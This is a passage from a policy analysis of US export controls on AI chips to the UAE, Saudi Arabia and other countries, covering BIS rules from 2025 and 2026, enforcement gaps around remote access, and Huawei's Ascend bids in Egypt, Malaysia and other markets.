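| G42 and its cloud unit Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed, with no expiry date |
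| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else | License needed, unless BIS approves a request to join the list |

The notice does not limit how many chips an approved recipient can import. In that respect, the UAE government and the listed companies are better off than any Tier 2 buyer would have been under the Diffusion Rule.

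BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply again to keep their status. It did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. Harithas worried that Tier 2 countries would move toward building their own computing industries, but this condition gives G42, the UAE's leading AI company, a strong incentive to become American, at least legally.

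The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons for easing export controls for the UAE that went well beyond chips. It cited the country's designation as a US Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's role as a trade hub and its work on export controls. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

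Emirati officials welcomed each step. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) said the November approval reflected the confidence between the two governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents A:5 status as formal recognition that the country is one of America's most trusted technology partners. Harithas predicted that governments would make polite public statements whatever they thought privately, so these statements aren't evidence against his argument. They do suggest, as he supposed, that the UAE cares about its rank as well as its supply of chips.

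Saudi Arabia has no equivalent status. The November 2026 rule restored the older license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster, and Saudi Arabia remains in D:4. Humain has its authorization from 2025 but needs new approval for further purchases. American companies also need licenses for Saudi Arabia, because the exemption they have in Malaysia does not apply there. Oracle can therefore supply its own data centers in Malaysia and the UAE without a license, but needs one for those in Saudi Arabia.

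### Could the chips still serve China?

Before any of these agreements existed, Winter-Levy set out several of the worries critics had about exporting chips to the Gulf. A government with physical access to a data center could steal model weights or seize the building. Chinese spies might find the Gulf easier to work in than the United States. Saudi agents had infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Saudi Arabia had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

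American officials answered that the deals came with "rigorous security guarantees", as a White House adviser put it in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). Patel and colleagues thought the risk of anyone shipping the chips on to China was overstated, because American companies or firms close to them would operate most of the machines. They quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, who said an inspector need only visit a data center and "count the server racks". This is a fairly good answer to the concern about smuggling, since racks of this size are hard to move unnoticed. Patel and colleagues also recommend unannounced inspections, because someone with physical access to a chip can fake the location it reports.

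Counting racks does not reveal who rents them, and until November 2026 US export controls did not forbid a Gulf data center from serving Chinese customers over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power remotely was not an export. Protection against such rentals in the Gulf therefore depended on promises to vet customers and on license conditions that were not public. Patel and colleagues concede that customer checks can fail, as when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made most of the processors for Huawei's AI chips after orders came through another company.

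The remote-access rule closes much of this gap, and it also applies to G42. BIS had written in July that approved status would not override its controls on particular uses and users, and the remote-access rule is one of those controls. The rule's threshold of about 200 GB300s is less than 1 percent of what G42 and Humain could each buy under their 2025 approvals, so inspectors would need detailed customer records to notice a violation.

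### Negotiated access or published requirements

Harithas wanted Tier 2A to give countries "clear graduation requirements". The UAE instead graduated through negotiation. The reasons BIS gave do not amount to requirements that another country could set out to meet, because few governments can offer military help against Iran or $1 trillion of investment.

Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, received the same authorization as G42 on the same day, yet eight months later only the UAE had gained a higher status. BIS has not said publicly whether Saudi Arabia needs better customs enforcement, a closer defense relationship or more investment in the United States to do the same. If BIS published a standard, the Saudi government would know what to fix and lenders could estimate when chips would arrive. Soliman similarly argues for publishing the security conditions imposed on G42 and Humain, so that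 companies could plan and every partner would face the same standards.

Negotiation has some advantages over a general standard. Washington could ask the UAE for matching investment, which no general standard would include, and it could give G42 a temporary approval instead of a permanent right. A government that meets a published test can demand the reward even if officials still distrust it. Published tiers can also insult the countries that fall short. One of Winter-Levy's industry sources warned that either caps or bespoke deals could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each country.

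But bargaining makes it easier to trade security for something else. Winter-Levy warned in 2024 that Trump might not press the Gulf states especially hard because of his close personal ties to many of their leaders. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened because the conditions are unpublished. Commerce could address much of this objection by publishing minimum requirements for inspections, customer checks and the protection of model weights, while still negotiating investment and defense privately.

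The July rule is a limited improvement. It names the approved companies and provides for a decision on new requests within 30 days, which is faster and clearer than the process Microsoft and G42 faced in 2024. Under the rule, BIS will also consider an applicant's compliance record. But the main test is still a case-by-case judgment of US national security and foreign policy interests, and only companies operating in the UAE can use the procedure.

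## Huawei's AI cloud abroad and the argument about lock-in

The Gulf states were willing to bargain with Washington because nobody else could sell them comparable chips in such numbers. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that makes Ascend AI chips, wants to become such a supplier. Harithas expected the Diffusion Rule to keep Huawei at a disadvantage in most foreign markets, although the rule did not ban exports of Ascend chips and he does not describe such a ban. His explanation of how this would happen is spread across his passages on lock-in and on China's shortage of computing power.

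The rule would have pushed Tier 2 companies to rent computing power from American hyperscalers and other Tier 1 cloud providers. Those that wanted to own a large cluster would have had to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers to win validated status. Huawei would have lost customers in both cases. Reducing that dependence could be expensive, because many countries had built their networks with cheap Chinese equipment.

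Customers would then store their data with the American provider, train their engineers on its systems and write software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which do not run on Ascend chips. To leave, they would have to move the data, retrain the staff and rebuild the applications. By the time Huawei had enough good chips to export, most customers would find switching too costly.

This argument is persuasive for a bank or a software company, which mainly wants reliable service, but less so for a government that wants machines under its own control, because renting from Amazon does not provide that.

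### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

The mechanism gives American suppliers a head start only if Huawei cannot deliver in the meantime. Harithas cites three figures as evidence that Huawei could not.

Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations per second (teraFLOPS), while Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chip performs 2,250, which makes it 5.6 to 8 times as fast. These appear to be 16-bit speeds. An H100 reaches 989 teraFLOPS, so matching one would take roughly three 910Bs. But customers buy clusters, and Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD links up to 384 of the newer 910C chips. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Huawei, because Harithas calls the 910B Huawei's most advanced chip but includes the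 910C in his production figures.

Of 263 AI models whose hardware Epoch AI had documented, only two used Ascend chips, while 31 Chinese organizations relied on Nvidia. This is good evidence that developers preferred Nvidia, even in China. It is weaker evidence of what foreign governments prefer, because many of them mainly want to run finished models. The data also leaves out every developer that kept its hardware secret.

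SemiAnalysis projected that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American labs and hyperscalers would deploy 14.3 million generally more powerful accelerators in the United States. But China's exports depend on how many chips it is willing to spare, and one percent of its total, or 18,000 chips, would be plenty for a small country's national project. Harithas assumed that Chinese customers would come first, and he was right about 2025. Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia that year with only a couple of thousand processors. According to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, the company offered its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs.

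Huawei now has better chips. It launched the Ascend 950PR in China in March 2026. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the buyers and that DeepSeek was running its latest models on the 950 line. But the line was still in limited production in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

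The performance gap between Huawei and Nvidia may not have narrowed much either, though it doesn't seem to have widened. Stan estimates that 2,008 Ascend chips, most or all of them from the 950 series, have roughly the training capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, it takes between four and seven Ascends to match one Nvidia chip, which is close to the ratio for the 910B and Blackwell. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because one uses peak speeds and the other typical training conditions.

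### Why the lock-in might not last

Harithas expected the arrangement to hold only under three conditions:

- Complying with American rules costs less than switching to another supplier.
- Alternative computing systems remain too inefficient to serve as a mid-range substitute.
- China's AI industry develops more slowly than Washington anticipates.

He argues that once a restricted market grows large enough, building alternatives eventually becomes more attractive than staying dependent. His main example is China, which began a huge push for technological self-sufficiency after the US sanctions on Huawei and ZTE in 2019. He anticipates the objection that Tier 2 countries, unlike China, would still get chips, and replies that governments do not base such decisions on chips alone. American economic pressure on close allies such as Canada would also make them wary of depending on the United States.

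China's example suggests that drift would be very slow. China had an enormous home market and a government willing to spend heavily, yet seven years later its best AI chips still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin. The Tier 2 countries had little in common except that the US rule put them in the same tier.

Harithas expects these countries to build a modest computing industry, which he calls a "Third Way". It would be good enough for everyday applications but would not match Nvidia. Neighbors might first pool resources in regional "compute corridors". Richer countries would then design chips for particular industrial tasks, or build AI accelerators on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. He concedes that most RISC-V work on AI is at an early stage.

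Manufacturing is the weak point in this plan. Harithas suggests that existing factories in Tier 2 countries could produce RISC-V accelerators, but the leading contract chipmakers are in Taiwan and South Korea, both Tier 1, and they depend on American equipment even when the chip design is open. The November 2026 rule may make manufacturing harder. Morrison Foerster reports that it gives chipmakers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest controls, and that the effect depends on where the designer is based.

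### Open models as a way out

A country can get some independence much more cheaply by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rule exempted these models from its control on model weights, and Harithas thought this would encourage Tier 2 countries to develop them. Washington would appear to be closing off its technology while China gave its own away through DeepSeek and others.

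He raises an objection to this incentive himself. Cloud providers might refuse to rent chips to a developer that cannot prove it will publish its model, because they might be liable for an illegal export if the developer kept the weights private.

The problem is real but probably solvable. A provider that controls the finished weights does not need to know what its customer intends. It could keep the weights on its own servers until the customer published them, and a contract could forbid any earlier transfer. Providers would still have been cautious, but a Tier 2 country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have reached 10^26 FLOP without renting computing power.

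Harithas recognizes that the objection also leaves most of the argument about drift intact. A country can adapt a Chinese model without training a frontier model, and a shortage of chips would encourage developers to make models more efficient, as DeepSeek had done. The drift hardly depended on the rule, because free models are attractive regardless of American regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights, so the specific legal incentive that worried Harithas is gone, but free models are still attractive.

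A country that uses Chinese models can still depend on American hardware, since many of these models run well on Nvidia chips. But the models can help Huawei indirectly. When DeepSeek adapts its models to Huawei's Ascend chips, it lowers the cost of switching to those chips, because a government that already uses the models would have less software to rebuild.

To compete, Harithas proposes that the United States give vetted Tier 2 researchers monitored access to computing at American universities and, in time, develop certification standards for "trusted" open models. Certification could help a cautious ministry choose between otherwise similar models. Neither measure would do much for a company that wants the best model it can download for free. American developers would have to release competitive open models to attract such a company, and Harithas proposes no way to get them to do so.

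### The case for selling early

The lock-in argument can also support the opposite policy. If switching is expensive, whoever sells first has a lasting advantage, so the United States should sell as many chips as it can before Huawei is ready. On this view, caps frustrate customers whom Huawei can win later.

Evidence from the Gulf gives some support to the argument about lock-in. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) counts dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018. Much of the activity was in surveillance and smart cities, and the largest contract with a public value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. G42 and Humain each received permission for much larger purchases, of up to 35,000 GB300s. Huawei would find it hard to displace those systems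 once engineers had built their work around them.

But Tier 2 countries could still have used American technology under the caps. Much of their demand would have moved from local owners to American cloud companies, whose customers would have become just as dependent on Nvidia's software. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about buyers who insist on owning their machines, especially governments. Huawei had so little to export in 2025 that refusing a customer then carried only a small risk of losing it to Huawei, but that risk would have grown as Huawei's production improved.

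### The warning about Ascend chips

On the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also acted more directly against Huawei. In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned companies in the United States and abroad that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item covered by US export rules if they know it is connected to a violation. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese AI chips are probably designed with American software, made with American equipment, or both. The designer would then need a license to send the design files to the factory, and the factory would need one to send back the finished chips. Involving certain companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, could also require a license. Without these licenses,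 the chips were probably made illegally, and anyone who knowingly used them could face fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would be especially serious for a foreign telecom company that still wanted to buy American technology.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but said the list was not exhaustive. The newer 950 series is not listed, but the same reasoning applies to any Chinese chip above the performance threshold. The only activity explicitly safe from enforcement is obtaining a chip solely for technical analysis. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, interprets the guidance as effectively a prohibition for both Americans and foreigners, although BIS wrote of risks and presumptions.

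The department issued the warning on the same day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, but the warning stayed in effect. When BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the provision that extends US controls to foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster. That provision is part of the legal basis for the Ascend guidance. Washington can therefore make switching to Huawei harder without limiting purchases from Nvidia, a possibility that Harithas does not discuss.

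### Offers, evaluations and sales

Huawei has nevertheless been looking for customers abroad:

| Market | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | Huawei approached buyers with a couple of thousand chips | Offer without a completed deal |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Huawei said it was studying whether to use Ascend 950 chips in its regional cloud | Internal study with no timeline |
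| Egypt, August 2026 | Huawei bid to supply 2,008 chips to the government | Bid |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | The government considered the Ascend 910C for a national AI project | Evaluation |
| Overseas cloud customers, November 30, 2026 | Huawei began offering computing on Ascend 950 clusters | Service on sale |

None of these is a signed chip purchase. According to Stan, as of late August Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal.

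Huawei's most concrete bid was in Egypt. It offered 1,408 chips from the 950 series for a training cloud and another 600, from either the same series or the older 910B, for two clusters to run finished models. Construction would take 12 months. The data centers were for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September.

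Xi and Egypt's President Sisi promised closer cooperation on AI but signed no agreement, according to Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). On September 9 Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center using Nvidia technology. The first phase would take three years and provide 20 megawatts for $200 million. Whitehead's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (2026) reported later that month that the government was still preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia.

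Lee treats the announcement as an American victory, and it fits the view that American supply crowds Huawei out. But the project's partners are Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, which is Nvidia's main partner in Africa. The State Department had been assembling a different group, so the new center may be separate from the government tender, in which case Huawei could still win that contract. The sequence also suggests that Egypt gained from having a Chinese offer. Harithas worried that countries would hedge and escape Washington's control, but in Egypt a Chinese bid prompted American officials to compete harder.

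Malaysia looks more like the drift he described. Its government was leaning toward Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under domestic control, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). The government was considering Huawei's 910C, one of the three chips BIS had named. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones.

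The reasons are less clear. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, cites Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as saying that Malaysia does not want merely to consume technology developed abroad, and a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the government saw the choice as purely commercial. Harithas's theory fits the first explanation better, since a good price from Huawei would be enough to explain a purely commercial choice.

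Huawei's cloud service could avoid some of the difficulties of exporting chips. Huawei can keep scarce processors in its own data centers, rent them to several customers and move capacity back to Chinese users when needed. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the system to sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Harithas considered reliability one of the advantages of American cloud companies, so it makes sense for Huawei to compete on it. However, the launch does not prove there is demand abroad, and the BIS guidance does not address whether renting an Ascend chip over the internet counts as using it.

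### Why these cases do not test the caps

The Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, so no buyer can have turned to Huawei because its country's allocation had run out. The Egyptian and Malaysian projects were probably too small for the caps to matter much anyway. Huawei offered Egypt the equivalent of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, and the low-volume exception would have let a single buyer import about 450 GB300s a year without a license. At the price Harithas uses, about $25,000 each, Malaysia's whole budget would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s. That is around 40 percent of the country allocation, although other Malaysian buyers would have drawn on the same allocation.

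Commerce was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement when Malaysia began considering Huawei, so difficulty getting US licenses is unlikely to explain its interest. Huawei had not completed a sale by late August, but the reason is hard to determine. Its limited production, the warning about Ascend chips and the availability of Nvidia's products could all have contributed. Since November 19, Telekom Malaysia has needed a US license to buy advanced Nvidia chips, which gives the government a new reason to consider Huawei. If the government now chooses Huawei's 910C, the November rule may have influenced the decision, but the January 2025 caps could not have.
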